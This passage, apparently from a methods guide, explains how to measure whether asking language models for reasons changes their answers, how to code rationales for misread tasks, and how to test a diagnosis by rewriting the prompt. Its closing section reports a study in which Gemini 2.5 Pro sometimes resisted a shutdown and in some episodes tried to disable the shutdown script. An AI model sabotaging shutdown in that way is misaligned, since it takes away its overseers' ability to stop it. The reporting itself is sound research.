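| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

For Qwen and Gemma, explaining afterward left the answers almost unchanged, but explaining first changed a fifth to a third of them. Explaining first also made their answers less supportive of the housing on average, by 0.16 and 0.36 points on a four-point scale. Phi's average barely moved, because 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

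The order also affected the explanations. Qwen and Phi mentioned distance over 30 percentage points more often when the explanation came before the choice, and Gemma mentioned it 14 points more often. A researcher who wanted to know whether the models took the question to be about distance could have reached different conclusions depending on the order.

Some of these differences are due to chance. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets the same prompt produce different answers, and Cai and colleagues don't report rerunning the choice-only condition, which would show how often this happened. The choice-first results give an upper bound. Suppose a model gives its most common choice-only answer to a question with probability *m*. Two choice-only runs then differ with probability at most 1 − *m*², which is at most 2(1 − *m*). A choice-only run and a run in any other format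 differ with probability at least 1 − *m*. So, apart from sampling error in the measured rates, chance disagreement is at most twice the choice-first rate.

The limit on chance disagreement is 2.8% for Gemma, so at least 32 points of the explanation-first difference are due to the request for an explanation. For Qwen the limit is 7.2%, which leaves at least 13 points due to the request. For Phi it is 41.2%, so chance could account for the whole difference, and the nearly even split between more and less supportive answers is what chance would produce. But Phi's answers in the main part of the study didn't vary at all within at least half of the groups that Cai and colleagues compared, so its true rate of chance disagreement is probably much lower than the limit. Repeating the choice-only condition would have settled the question.

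Phi's choice-first result also raises the possibility that a model answers differently when the prompt also asks for an explanation. A model reads the whole prompt before it answers, including any request for an explanation afterward. If several questions share a conversation, it also reads its explanations of earlier answers before giving the next one. Reactivity can therefore occur even when the answer comes first, as it did among the students who reported afterward.

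The kind of explanation a prompt asks for can change a model's choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models pairs of gambles and asked for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or a choice with a brief mathematical one. They ran each version ten times and measured how closely the choices matched those of an agent that always maximizes its expected payoff. Among conversational models, which lack special training in mathematical reasoning, asking for a one-sentence explanation usually brought the choices closer to that agent's, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them away again. The mathematical request may have made these models write more without making them calculate better.

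Most of the models trained to reason were more stable. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, chose in much the same way whatever explanation they were asked to give. But Gemini-2.5-Pro behaved much like the conversational models, and the choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed significantly when they had to give a mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues didn't separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it, so their results don't show which order was responsible for the changes.

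Ku and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a sharper contrast. Models that reasoned first chose gambles almost entirely rationally, but without reasoning they made noisy choices and sometimes ignored the probabilities. An investigator who wanted to know why a model ignored the probabilities would learn little by asking it to reason, because it would then take them into account.

### Measuring reactivity

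To measure reactivity for a particular task, an investigator can run the same items under three conditions:

1. **Silent:** the ordinary prompt, with no request for reasons.
2. **Answer-first:** the same prompt with a request to answer and then explain.
3. **Rationale-first:** the same prompt with a request to explain and then answer.

The investigator should also run the silent condition a second time, with each item in a new conversation. The disagreement between the two silent runs shows how often the answer changes by chance. The investigator then subtracts it from the disagreement between the silent condition and each of the others.

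For the grading task, the items could be 200 lists of scores that each include at least one absence, since both readings give the same answer when there are no absences. The investigator should compare readings rather than raw numbers. An answer of 75 and a slip such as 71.67 may both come from leaving the absence out, whereas 56.25 comes from keeping it in the divisor. The investigator can sort each answer into one of three groups: absence excluded, absence counted as zero, or neither. A slip that matches neither reading's result goes into the last group unless the written work shows which reading produced it.

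Suppose the comparisons come out as follows. These numbers are invented.

| Comparison | Lists on which the reading differed | Rate | Rate minus silent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent and silent again | 16 of 200 | 8% | |
| Silent and answer-first | 20 of 200 | 10% | 2 points |
| Silent and rationale-first | 58 of 200 | 29% | 21 points |

Asking for reasons first changed the reading on roughly a fifth of the lists beyond what chance would explain. Treating the rates as independent, which is only approximately right, gives a 95% range of about 14 to 28 points for this effect and about −4 to 8 points for the answer-first condition. The answer-first data are therefore compatible with either no effect or a modest one. A study of 20 lists would have been nearly useless for this purpose because its ranges would be about three times as wide.

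The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose that on 46 of the 58 lists the model counted the absence as zero when it answered without explaining but excluded it when it explained. On 7 it did the reverse, and the other 5 involved answers in the "neither" group. Chance would produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so a split of 46 to 7 means that asking for reasons pushes the model toward the intended reading. The rationales therefore make the misunderstanding look rarer than it is in ordinary use.

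*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* used a test based on this logic, called McNemar's exact test. On one set of 77 questions, Claude Opus 4 got six right only with reasoning and none right only without it. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would have been 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. GPT-5's split was four to none, which has a probability of 12.5% and is much weaker evidence. The test detects only a net shift, so it complements the disagreement rate but can't replace it. For example, it would detect almost nothing in Phi's survey answers, where the changes in the two directions nearly canceled.

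Subtracting the silent noise can also miss a real effect. Suppose a model counts absences as zero in 60% of silent runs and excludes them in the other 40%. Two silent runs will disagree 48% of the time. If the model always counts absences as zero when asked for reasons first, a silent run and a rationale-first run will disagree only 40% of the time. The subtraction gives −8 points, even though asking for reasons has made the model consistent.

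Running the rationale-first condition twice as well solves this problem. Let *p* be the proportion of silent answers that follow a given reading, and *q* the proportion of rationale-first answers that do. The investigator subtracts the average of the two conditions' noise rates, and for each item the expected result is

disagreement − (silent noise + rationale-first noise)/2 = ½ Σ(*p* − *q*)²,

where the sum covers all the readings. This quantity can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model follows each reading equally often in both conditions. For the undecided model it is 40 − (48 + 0)/2, or 16 points. In the example of the 200 lists, if two rationale-first runs disagreed on 6% of them, it would be 29 − (8 + 6)/2, or 22 points, which is almost the same as the simpler estimate.

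### Getting a silent answer

Models don't always leave out their reasoning when they are supposed to. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the reasoning mode of several models and checked what they wrote before their answers. On open-ended mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out at least one step of reasoning in 99.9% of its responses. A strict instruction to give only the final answer raised the share of answer-only responses from nearly zero to about 40%, averaged over five models, but lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed at around 85% whichever instruction the models received.

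The form of the question greatly affected how often the model gave a bare answer, even when the content was the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B. The model gave a bare answer 10.5% of the time to the original questions, 62.5% when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, and never when it had to produce the answer itself. This suggests that proposing an answer for the model to check is an easy way to get bare answers, but it's risky for studying interpretation. "Is the average 56.25?" shows the model a number that fits one particular reading, which may lead it to consider a reading it wouldn't have used otherwise.

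Items that the model can solve without written work are safer, such as scores of 90 and 60 with one absence. An answer of 75 or 50 then shows how the model read the task. With a harder list, the model could answer wrongly because it had no room to calculate, and the investigator might mistake this for a change of reading. The investigator also should not discard every silent response that contains some working, because the remaining ones would come disproportionately from easy lists.

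If the model writes "225 ÷ 4 = 56.25" in response to the teacher's ordinary prompt, that response is the right baseline, even though it shows some working. It should be compared with what the model does when the teacher also asks for reasons. Telling the model to write only the number would be another intervention, with its own effects.

### When the request changes a lot

If asking for reasons changes the model's behavior a lot, the investigator shouldn't use explanations given before the answer to diagnose what the model does when it isn't asked for reasons. Those explanations are still evidence about what it does when it is asked, which may be enough if the finished system will always ask for reasons. The investigator should test the model the way people will use it.

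Otherwise, it is usually best to get the answer with the ordinary prompt and ask for an explanation in the next message. Because the request comes after the answer, it can't have affected it. This removes reactivity, but not the errors that Russo and colleagues found in reports made afterward. The investigator should therefore use the explanation only to choose which reading to test, and run the test on answers given without reasons, each in its own conversation.

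Russo and colleagues also recommended choosing instructions so that any remaining distortion is of the least harmful kind. They considered a change in the thinking itself unacceptable, gaps in the report less serious, and a slower response usually unimportant. For a model, this would mean preferring a request that yields a sparse explanation without changing the answers to one that yields a detailed explanation but changes a fifth of them. Because one-sentence and mathematical explanations had such different effects on the models that Ge and colleagues tested, it's worth measuring reactivity for more than one version of the request.

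Keeping only the rationales from lists where the silent and rationale-first answers agree would exclude the cases the teacher most needs to understand. In the example, 142 of 200 lists would remain. Their rationales at least accompany the same reading that the model used in silence, but explaining didn't affect those cases. The analysis would lose the 46 lists on which the model counted absences as zero until it had to explain.

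Large reactivity can also help explain the misunderstanding. If explaining first usually leads the model to exclude the absence, the model can infer the intended reading from the existing instruction, even though it often doesn't when it answers directly. The teacher might keep the request for reasons in the prompt as a remedy. But the investigator should check that the model's reading changed, because if the wrong answers were slips like 71.67, the written work may have improved only the arithmetic.

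### Models that always reason first

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, without being asked. The trace may heavily influence the answer, but it is part of the model's ordinary behavior, and reading it afterward doesn't change the answer. So if the teacher can see the trace that led to 56.25, reactivity is not a reason to distrust it, although the trace may still be unfaithful.

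Reactivity is a concern again if the investigator can't see the trace and has to request an explanation in the reply. The baseline should then be the model with its usual reasoning and no such request. A model that replies only "56.25" may still have reasoned out of the user's sight, so the investigator should keep the reasoning setting the same in every condition. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that a request may change behavior less in these models, but three of them were exceptions, so the investigator should still check.

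Switching the reasoning off is a different test, which shows what the model would do without its trace. It isn't always possible. Liu and colleagues couldn't do it with OpenAI's o1-preview, so they compared that model's 57.7% on a sample of the letter-string problems with GPT-4o's 94% when answering directly. People often quote this 36-point gap as the harm done by reasoning, but it comes from two different models. GPT-4o's own 23-point drop with reasoning on the full set is better evidence. Telling a reasoning model to answer directly may not work either, since *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such models may ignore the instruction.

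Where a model's reasoning can be switched on and off, comparing the two settings can show whether a misreading depends on the trace. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) made this comparison in three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B while studying how a plausible-looking methodology makes models more willing to rely on a source. On the study's scale, the effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.53 with reasoning and 0.48 without. For Qwen, it was 0.24 with reasoning and 0.11 without. Every model showed the effect with reasoning off, although reasoning roughly doubled it in Qwen. If a model counts absences as zero with reasoning both on and off, the misreading doesn't originate in the trace.

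## Coding rationales for signs of a misread task

Skimming a few hundred rationales for sentences that look like misunderstandings is quick but prone to bias. An investigator who already suspects that the model counts absences as zero will tend to notice "counts as zero" and pass over "leave it out". Protocol analysis reduces this risk. Researchers divide each verbal report into segments and assign each segment to a category by rules they set in advance. Applying this method to a model's rationales produces counts that someone else can check.

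### From text to codes

Each segment should contain only one claim or step. A rationale may state one reading of the task and use another in its calculations, and coders who label it as a whole have to choose one label for both. The table splits an invented rationale for the grading task into segments and codes how each one treats the absence.

| Segment | Code |
|---|---|
| "There are four entries, and one is an absence." | No reading stated |
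| "The absence is excluded," | Excludes the absence |
| "so it earns zero marks." | Counts the absence as zero |
| "80 + 70 + 75 = 225." | No reading stated |
| "225 ÷ 4 = 56.25." | Keeps the absence in the divisor |

A coder who labeled the whole text at once might stop at "excluded" and record that the model read the task as intended. The segments show that the model took "excluded" to mean "given no credit".

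What counts as a segment depends on the task. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, recorded people thinking aloud while they tried to combine four numbers to make 24. The researchers treated each attempt as a search and coded its arithmetic operations and subgoals. A question like "Can I make 12?" counted as a subgoal even if the person hadn't said how they would get from 12 to 24. The text alone doesn't settle such cases, so investigators need to write down rules for them before they start.

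Each category needs a rule for which wording is enough and which near misses don't count. For "counts the absence as zero", the text might have to give the absence a score of zero. Dividing by four wouldn't be enough, because a model that always divides by four would do the same. Coders also need categories for segments with no stated reading and for unclear segments, or they will force these into the other categories. The investigator can revise the rules while coding a first batch of rationales, but should then freeze them and code a fresh batch.

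Coders shouldn't know whether the answer was right, which reading the investigator suspects, or which version of the prompt the model received. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong will look for a mistake and probably find one. Removing the final answer from the text helps, although the arithmetic may still reveal it. Categories that describe readings of the task rather than errors also help. A coder can record that a segment counts an absence as zero without knowing what the teacher wanted, and the investigator can compare the codes with the intended reading afterward.

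### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same rules independently, their agreement shows how much the codes depend on who assigned them. Suppose they sort 100 rationales as follows.

| | Second coder: misreading | Second coder: other |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: misreading | 30 | 10 |
| First coder: other | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80%, but some of this agreement would occur by chance. Each coder uses "misreading" for 40% of the rationales. If they assigned their labels at random in those proportions, both would choose "misreading" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and "other" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and so they would agree on 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how much better they did than this:

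κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

The coders achieved 58% of the possible improvement over chance (a kappa of .58), which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement. With only 100 rationales, the 95% confidence interval is about .42 to .75. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more coders.

Kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree. If two coders read 100 rationales, and both see a misreading in 2, neither does in 88, and only one does in the other 10 (5 for each coder), they agree on 90% but kappa is only .23. The same thing happened in *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a set of engineering problems for testing models. Expert reviewers approved nearly all of the problem templates, and kappa was .589, while a statistic less sensitive to lopsided categories was .914.

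An investigator should therefore report the table of counts along with kappa. The counts also show how far to trust the "misreading" label. When one coder applies it, the other agrees in 30 of 40 cases in the first example and 2 of 7 in the second.

High agreement shows that the coders apply the rules consistently, but both can still be wrong. If they both treat "divided by four" as proof of the zero reading, they will agree perfectly about a model that always divides by four and misdiagnose it every time.

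### Separating a misread goal from other errors

Many category schemes don't separate misreadings of the task from other causes of a wrong answer. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that is meant to do so, developed from failed runs by AI agents. Annotators first marked every failure in a run, with a short description and a reason. They then identified the critical failure, the earliest one from which the agent did not recover, and categorized the run by that failure alone. This matters for long runs because they can contain many failures. The 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents that browses the web and works with files, contained 295 failures in total.

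The annotators derived nine categories from runs in three settings, then fixed the definitions and applied them to a fourth. Each category has a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Four of the nine are easy to confuse when an agent does something other than what the user wanted. For each of these four, the table gives the deciding criterion and the category's share of critical failures in each setting.

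| Category | What the coder has to establish | Retail service (39 runs) | Cloud incidents (42) | Web and files (44) | Mixed tasks (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent–plan misalignment | The agent pursued another goal or broke a key constraint because it misunderstood | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent had the right goal and enough information but departed from the required steps | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
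| Under-specified user intent | A specific piece of necessary information was missing | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent's reasoning contradicted or ignored part of a result it had received | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |

In the grading task, a model that takes "excluded" to mean "given no credit" belongs in the first category. A model that plans to leave the absence out but skips that step belongs in the second. If the teacher never said what to do about absences, the case belongs in the third.

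The first category is the important one here, but it's the least well defined. The list of categories describes it as misinterpreting the user's goal and so producing a wrong plan, while a later passage describes it as forming "the wrong plan from the correct intent". An agent that has the right goal but pursues it badly hasn't misread the task. In one annotated run, the annotators gave this label to an agent's repeated attempts to get information by email because they considered emailing a poor strategy. The checklist doesn't fully solve the problem either, because to use it the coder must decide whether the agent acted out of misunderstanding, which is what the coder is trying to determine.

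Barke and colleagues report a mean pairwise kappa of .89 among three annotators on 30 runs. But a misread goal was the critical failure in only 10 of the 125 runs in the settings they sampled from, so about two or three of the 30 would have had one. The annotators could have disagreed about all of those without lowering kappa much. Measuring how reliably people recognize misread goals would require a sample with many more of them.

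Other schemes divide errors differently. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through the command line. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, defined as an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. In the paper's example, an agent sees that the program sudo is missing and concludes that it lacks permission to create a folder. The agent understood the request but was wrong about its permissions. Another 14.9% of failures came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement, a category that doesn't distinguish misreading a requirement from losing track of it. These categories are useful for improving agents, but they don't show what share of failures came from misread tasks.

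### Why the share of misreadings varies

The most common type of error varies by study. In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined 98 wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave to questions about tables in scientific papers. They attributed 73% to comprehension, 17% to calculation, 7% to picking the wrong row, column or value, and 3% to losing track of intermediate results. Gull and colleagues had three experts read each of 137 wrong answers that four models gave to their engineering problems. Calculation slips made up the majority of errors for three models and were the largest category for the fourth.

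The tasks probably account for much of this difference. One question about a table asks which language is hardest for a particular speech model and which other models have a different hardest language. The model answering it has to infer which scores to use, that it should average them across several tests and that the lowest average means "hardest". The engineering problems leave much less to misinterpret because, like exam questions, they state the quantities, name the one to find and have a single computable answer. Difficulty also mattered, as wrong setups, wrong formulas and invented facts were rarer on the easy engineering problems than on harder ones.

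The categories also differ. In the table study, "comprehension" covers misunderstanding what a row or column represents as well as misreading the question. The engineering scheme has no category for misreading, so misunderstanding a problem would presumably be coded as "wrong setup."

Both studies had rules for classifying answers with several errors, and such rules can inflate a category. Wang and colleagues classified each answer by its earliest unrecoverable error. Because understanding the question comes first, if a model misread a question and then miscalculated, its answer counted only as a comprehension failure. In the engineering study, experts chose the first category that applied from a list that ended with calculation. Both rules put other categories ahead of calculation, so they can't explain why calculation dominated in only one study.

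The earliest-error rule limits what a count of misreadings can predict. Correcting the misreading in 73% of the wrong answers would not necessarily make them right, since the model might still have made other mistakes later. Wang and colleagues gave four other models a correct step-by-step plan for every question, and accuracy rose by at most 6.2 percentage points. Those models may have made fewer comprehension errors than DeepSeek-V3.2, but the result is a reason not to assume that clearer wording would fix every wrong answer that contains a misreading.

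The share of failures that involve a misreading depends on the system, even on one kind of task. Zhao and colleagues group false premises and neglected requirements with other misuses of available information, and this category accounted for 44% of failures in one combination of model and agent software and 80% in another. An investigator therefore can't use the share from a published study to estimate how likely a misreading is in a new case.

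### How far to trust human coders

People can agree closely about why a model failed. The three experts in the engineering study had a Fleiss' kappa of .912. For the coding agents, kappa between two annotators ranged from .78 to .94, depending on the label. However, these two annotators were reviewing labels and supporting evidence drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, and people agree more often when they start from the same suggestion.

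*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a set of agent runs for testing whether models can recognize unsafe behavior. Reviewers who checked the labels that came with the runs changed 67 of the 497 failure-mode labels, or 13%. When three other people labeled 50 of the unsafe runs from scratch, their choices differed from the reviewed labels 33% of the time. Some runs may fit several labels, and a reviewer who sees a defensible one has no reason to change it. Starting from draft labels can therefore make coding look more certain than it is.

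In the same exercise, the three annotators matched the reviewed labels 84.7% of the time on where the risk came from and on what harm resulted, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent failed. These are raw percentages, not kappas, and the annotators had to choose among 14 failure modes, some with similar meanings. Saying that a model misread its task is also a claim about how it failed, so coders looking for misread tasks may have the same difficulty.

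Survey researchers have found that asking more questions can lead interviewers to see problems that others don't. *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (Conrad and Blair, 2009) compared two groups of interviewers who tested draft survey questions. One group could probe only what respondents had explicitly reported, and the other could probe whenever they thought it appropriate. The interviewers and independent judges then decided whether each respondent had a problem with the question. Agreement was low overall. Interviewers with more freedom found more potential problems, but the judges agreed less about them. In both groups, interviewers who probed beyond what a respondent had said tended to report problems that most judges couldn't find, which Conrad and Blair call false alarms.

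This is a reason to code a model's original rationale separately from its answers to follow-up questions, and to have someone other than the questioner do the coding. A doubt about absences that appears only after the investigator raises the subject should have its own code.

Conrad and Blair also found that, although the judges often disagreed about individual reports, they reached fairly consistent conclusions across all the interviews about which questions most needed repair. Coding may similarly be better at identifying which of a teacher's ten instructions causes the most trouble than at explaining a single wrong answer.

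### Model coders

Coding by hand is slow. The 170 agent runs in the AgentRx study took 62.5 hours to code. Two people coding 50 recordings of the number game needed over 8 hours each on average, a pace at which the full set of 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 in under 2 hours for $74. All seven models that Wurgaft and colleagues tested agreed with the human coders less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best came fairly close. A program also checked the models' work for impossible steps, such as using a number that was no longer available, and sent errors back for correction. Investigators who use a model to code rationales can at least have a program check that every passage the model quotes appears in the rationale.

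Arithmetic steps are easier to recognize than misread goals. Barke and colleagues gave GPT-5 their checklist and asked it to classify the retail failures. In six of these, the critical failure was a misread goal. GPT-5 judged each of the six three times and was right in one of the 18 judgments. It overused the category for agents that understood the goal but didn't follow instructions, so an investigator who relied on it would have taken misunderstanding for disobedience.

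GPT-5 did much better, getting 11 of 18 right, when it also received a log of rules the agent had broken. Software derived these rules from the store's policy, the available tools and the run so far. One rule, for example, checked whether the number of T-shirt options the agent reported matched the store's data. Six runs are too few to establish an accuracy rate, and the log didn't help with the 13 failures caused by missing information. GPT-5 identified none of those in either condition. The log could also mislead by drawing attention to a late symptom instead of the error that led to it. Still, specific evidence about what went wrong evidently helped more than a definition of misunderstanding.

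Models can also be poor judges of whether reasoning is correct. Li and colleagues, who proposed the four access tiers, had a jury of three OpenAI models assess how three other models analyzed security flaws in computer code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and labeled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the assessed models, the jury matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while labeling everything "correct" would have matched 53%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (about 31% here), was .16 for that model. The highest kappa for any of the three was .29, compared with .56 between two humans who had the same material.

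The jury was especially unlikely to call an analysis wrong, and did so for only 4 of the 34 that humans had judged incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted a model's argument that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for copying it. The argument is coherent but wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

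These results probably understate what a model jury can do. Li and colleagues deliberately chose cases with many jury errors, and a jury of models from three companies did better at separating correct analyses from the rest. The jury also judged correctness rather than the type of error. But a model coder that accepts a coherent argument about memory might also accept a coherent excuse for a wrong answer, such as the claim that a salt flat can't be south of a river on another continent. When the researchers tried to fix the jury's leniency by requiring it to quote evidence from the code, it called almost nothing correct.

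A coder that does well on a test set can still make many mistakes on the full set. Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, used GPT-4o to find six kinds of argument in about 3,000 emails. GPT-4o had done well in testing, but when a person checked 60 of its positive labels for each kind of argument, between 8% and 54% were wrong. One likely reason is that the test emails contained a higher share of positive cases than the full set. Suppose a coder catches 90% of misreadings and wrongly flags 5% of the rationales without one. About 5% of its flags will be false if half the rationales contain a misreading, but about half will be false if only one in 20 does.

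In a second request, GPT-4o reread each email it had labeled, together with its reason for the label, and could withdraw the label if it found one of two common mistakes. This raised the two worst-performing categories from .52 to .69 and from .55 to .79 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers had identified the two mistakes by reading the model's errors themselves, so the improvement still depended on human coding.

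### Judging the answer before reading the rationale

To keep a persuasive rationale from influencing the verdict, an investigator can use the task alone to decide whether the answer is right. The teacher knows that the average should be 75, so 56.25 is wrong whatever the model wrote. The rationale then helps to classify the error. Dunivin and colleagues followed a similar rule when they checked GPT-4o's labels. The checker used the email and the category's definition to decide whether each label was right, and used GPT-4o's reason only to find the passage it had relied on and to classify any mistake. The researchers acknowledge that reading the reason may still have influenced the verdict. An investigator can avoid this by having one person judge the answers and another code the rationales.

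The rule also applies when the answer is correct. If a rationale counts an absence as zero in a list where every score is zero, it will still reach the right average. The grader should mark the answer correct, and the coder should still record that the rationale counted the absence as zero.

When a task has more than one defensible answer, the judge should record all of them rather than choose the one the teacher wanted. Otherwise, the judge will count a flaw in the task's wording as the model's mistake.

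### Coding successful runs

An investigator who codes only failed runs can't tell whether a sign of misreading is related to failure, because successful runs may show it too. Suppose a sentence that loosely restates the instruction appears in 60% of failed runs and 40% of successful ones. The sign is then only 1.5 times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. If half of all runs fail, finding the sign raises the probability of failure from 50% to 60%. If a fifth fail, it raises the probability from 20% to about 27%.

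Small samples make this ratio very uncertain. With 100 runs of each kind, the 95% range for a ratio of 1.5 is about 1.1 to 2.0. With 20 of each, it is about 0.8 to 2.9, so the sign might be more common in successes. A random sample of successes is enough to estimate how often the sign appears in them, so the investigator doesn't have to code every one.

Visible signs of error in a coding agent's run are almost no help in predicting whether the run will fail. Zhao and colleagues found them in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones, and 71% of the successful agents had recovered from at least one error.

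The agent's next actions were more informative. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. Agents thus ignored every signal about eight times as often in failed runs. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the researchers stopped counting responses in a failed run once recovery had become impossible. Half the failed runs had reached that point by about step 12, which left those agents little time to respond. The annotators also worked backward from known failures, which may have affected how they interpreted ambiguous behavior.

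### Misreadings that the trace corrects

Comparing failures with successes requires a rule for misreadings that the model corrects. A model may write, "Four entries, so divide by 4. Wait, the absence is excluded, so divide by 3," and answer 75. If the coder records only that the zero reading appears, this trace will look the same as one that ends with 56.25. Recording only the final reading would omit the hesitation, which suggests that the wording gave the model some difficulty.

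It is better to code each reading of the task as considered, adopted or abandoned. A model that writes "Or should the absence count as zero?" has considered a reading but hasn't adopted it. GPT-4o made a related mistake with the emails, treating debates about whether a criterion should matter as uses of that criterion. The last reading that the model adopts and doesn't abandon in the trace is its stated interpretation. Abandoned readings don't explain the answer, but if many traces start with the same one, the instruction is worth rewriting.

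The coder also has to check whether the model applied the correction to its calculation. A model might write that the absence should be left out after all, but still report the 56.25 it had worked out under the abandoned reading. This deserves its own code because the model identified the right reading but failed to use it.

An agent may correct its stated reasoning after it has already acted, so a coder also has to decide whether the run recovered. People can disagree about this. In one run, a web-browsing agent couldn't open the documents it needed, and an earlier dataset listed this as the cause of failure. Barke and colleagues disagreed because the system had switched to another agent that could handle files and carried on. They traced the failure to a later step, when the second agent tried to open a file at a location that didn't exist.

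Coders can judge only in hindsight whether an error was recoverable. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable if the agent didn't recover from it, which doesn't prove that it couldn't have. Coders must know how the run ended to apply such a rule, so they can't do it blind. Coding in two passes keeps the first one blind. In that pass, coders who don't know the outcome mark every reading of the task and whether the text abandons it. In the second, someone who knows the outcome decides which of the remaining misreadings, if any, could explain it. That choice is still a hypothesis, which the investigator can test by changing the task.

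## Testing a diagnosis by rewriting the task

Even if a coder finds that most of a model's rationales count absences as zero, that misreading may not be what causes the wrong averages. The teacher can test whether it is by changing the instruction. If the model took "excluded" to mean "given no credit", adding "Use only the tests the student sat" should stop it from answering 56.25. An edit of the same length that is unrelated to absences should make little difference.

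Rewriting the task is a counterfactual test, in which an investigator changes one part of the input and checks whether the behavior changes as the diagnosis predicts. The rationale only supplies the hypothesis, so the test works even if the rationale is unfaithful. Aditya and Gerson took the same approach in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates why models cheated, deceived or deliberately underperformed in simulated tasks. They read the traces for possible explanations, but found that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to check them.

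### Controls for the test

Almost any edit will change some of a model's answers. A longer prompt may make the model more careful, and two runs of the same prompt can differ by chance. A placebo edit, an irrelevant edit of the same length as the real one, shows how large these effects are. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a placebo to test a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that weren't there. The placebo was a reminder of about the same length. In two of the three tasks, it only asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Both reminders changed the network's internal activity, but only the real one substantially increased activity associated with analytical and causal reasoning.

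For the grading task, the teacher could run three versions of the instruction on the same 200 lists. These results are invented.

| Sentence added to "Find the average, with absences excluded" | Lists on which the model counted absences as zero |
|---|---|
| None | 120 (60%) |
| "Round the result to two decimal places." | 108 (54%) |
| "Use only the tests the student sat." | 10 (5%) |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. On that comparison, the clarification accounts for 49 points rather than 55, with a 95% range of about 41 to 57 if the runs are independent.

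The clarification should supply the intended reading without solving any other part of the task. "Divide the total by 3" would correct the answer for the student with three scores, whatever had caused the error. A clarification can also rule out more than one misreading. "Use only the tests the student sat" might correct a model that counts absences as zero, but also one that always divides by four. "An absence is not a score of zero" is a narrower test because it should not change the answer of a model that always divides by four.

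As another control, the teacher can keep the original wording but use lists with no absences, so that the readings don't conflict. If the model gets many of those wrong too, the word "excluded" isn't the whole problem. The teacher should also test the new wording on lists that weren't used to write it, because someone who tries ten wordings on the same 20 lists may find one that works by luck. Running both wordings on other models shows whether the original instruction misleads models in general or only this one.

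### Why Gemini did not shut down at once

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. The cause might have been self-preservation, or confusion about which instruction took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* compared these explanations by rewriting the instructions.

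Researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep requesting math problems until there were none left and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a message that the next request would shut the model down, before it could submit its answers. They counted an episode as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
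|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing the shutdown took priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

In the first version, actions such as submitting answers early or saving results counted as noncompliance, so the 93% of episodes in which the model didn't comply weren't all sabotage. Nobody had told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, either. The 16% noncompliance rate in the second version is more troubling, because the model had been told to comply. In some of those episodes it only looked through the files, but in others it tried to disable the shutdown script.

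In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote in its trace that it needed a way to complete its main task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. A model judge, whose classifications people spot-checked, found this speculation in 89% of the noncompliant episodes in the second version and 33% in the first. One of the researchers later compared the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

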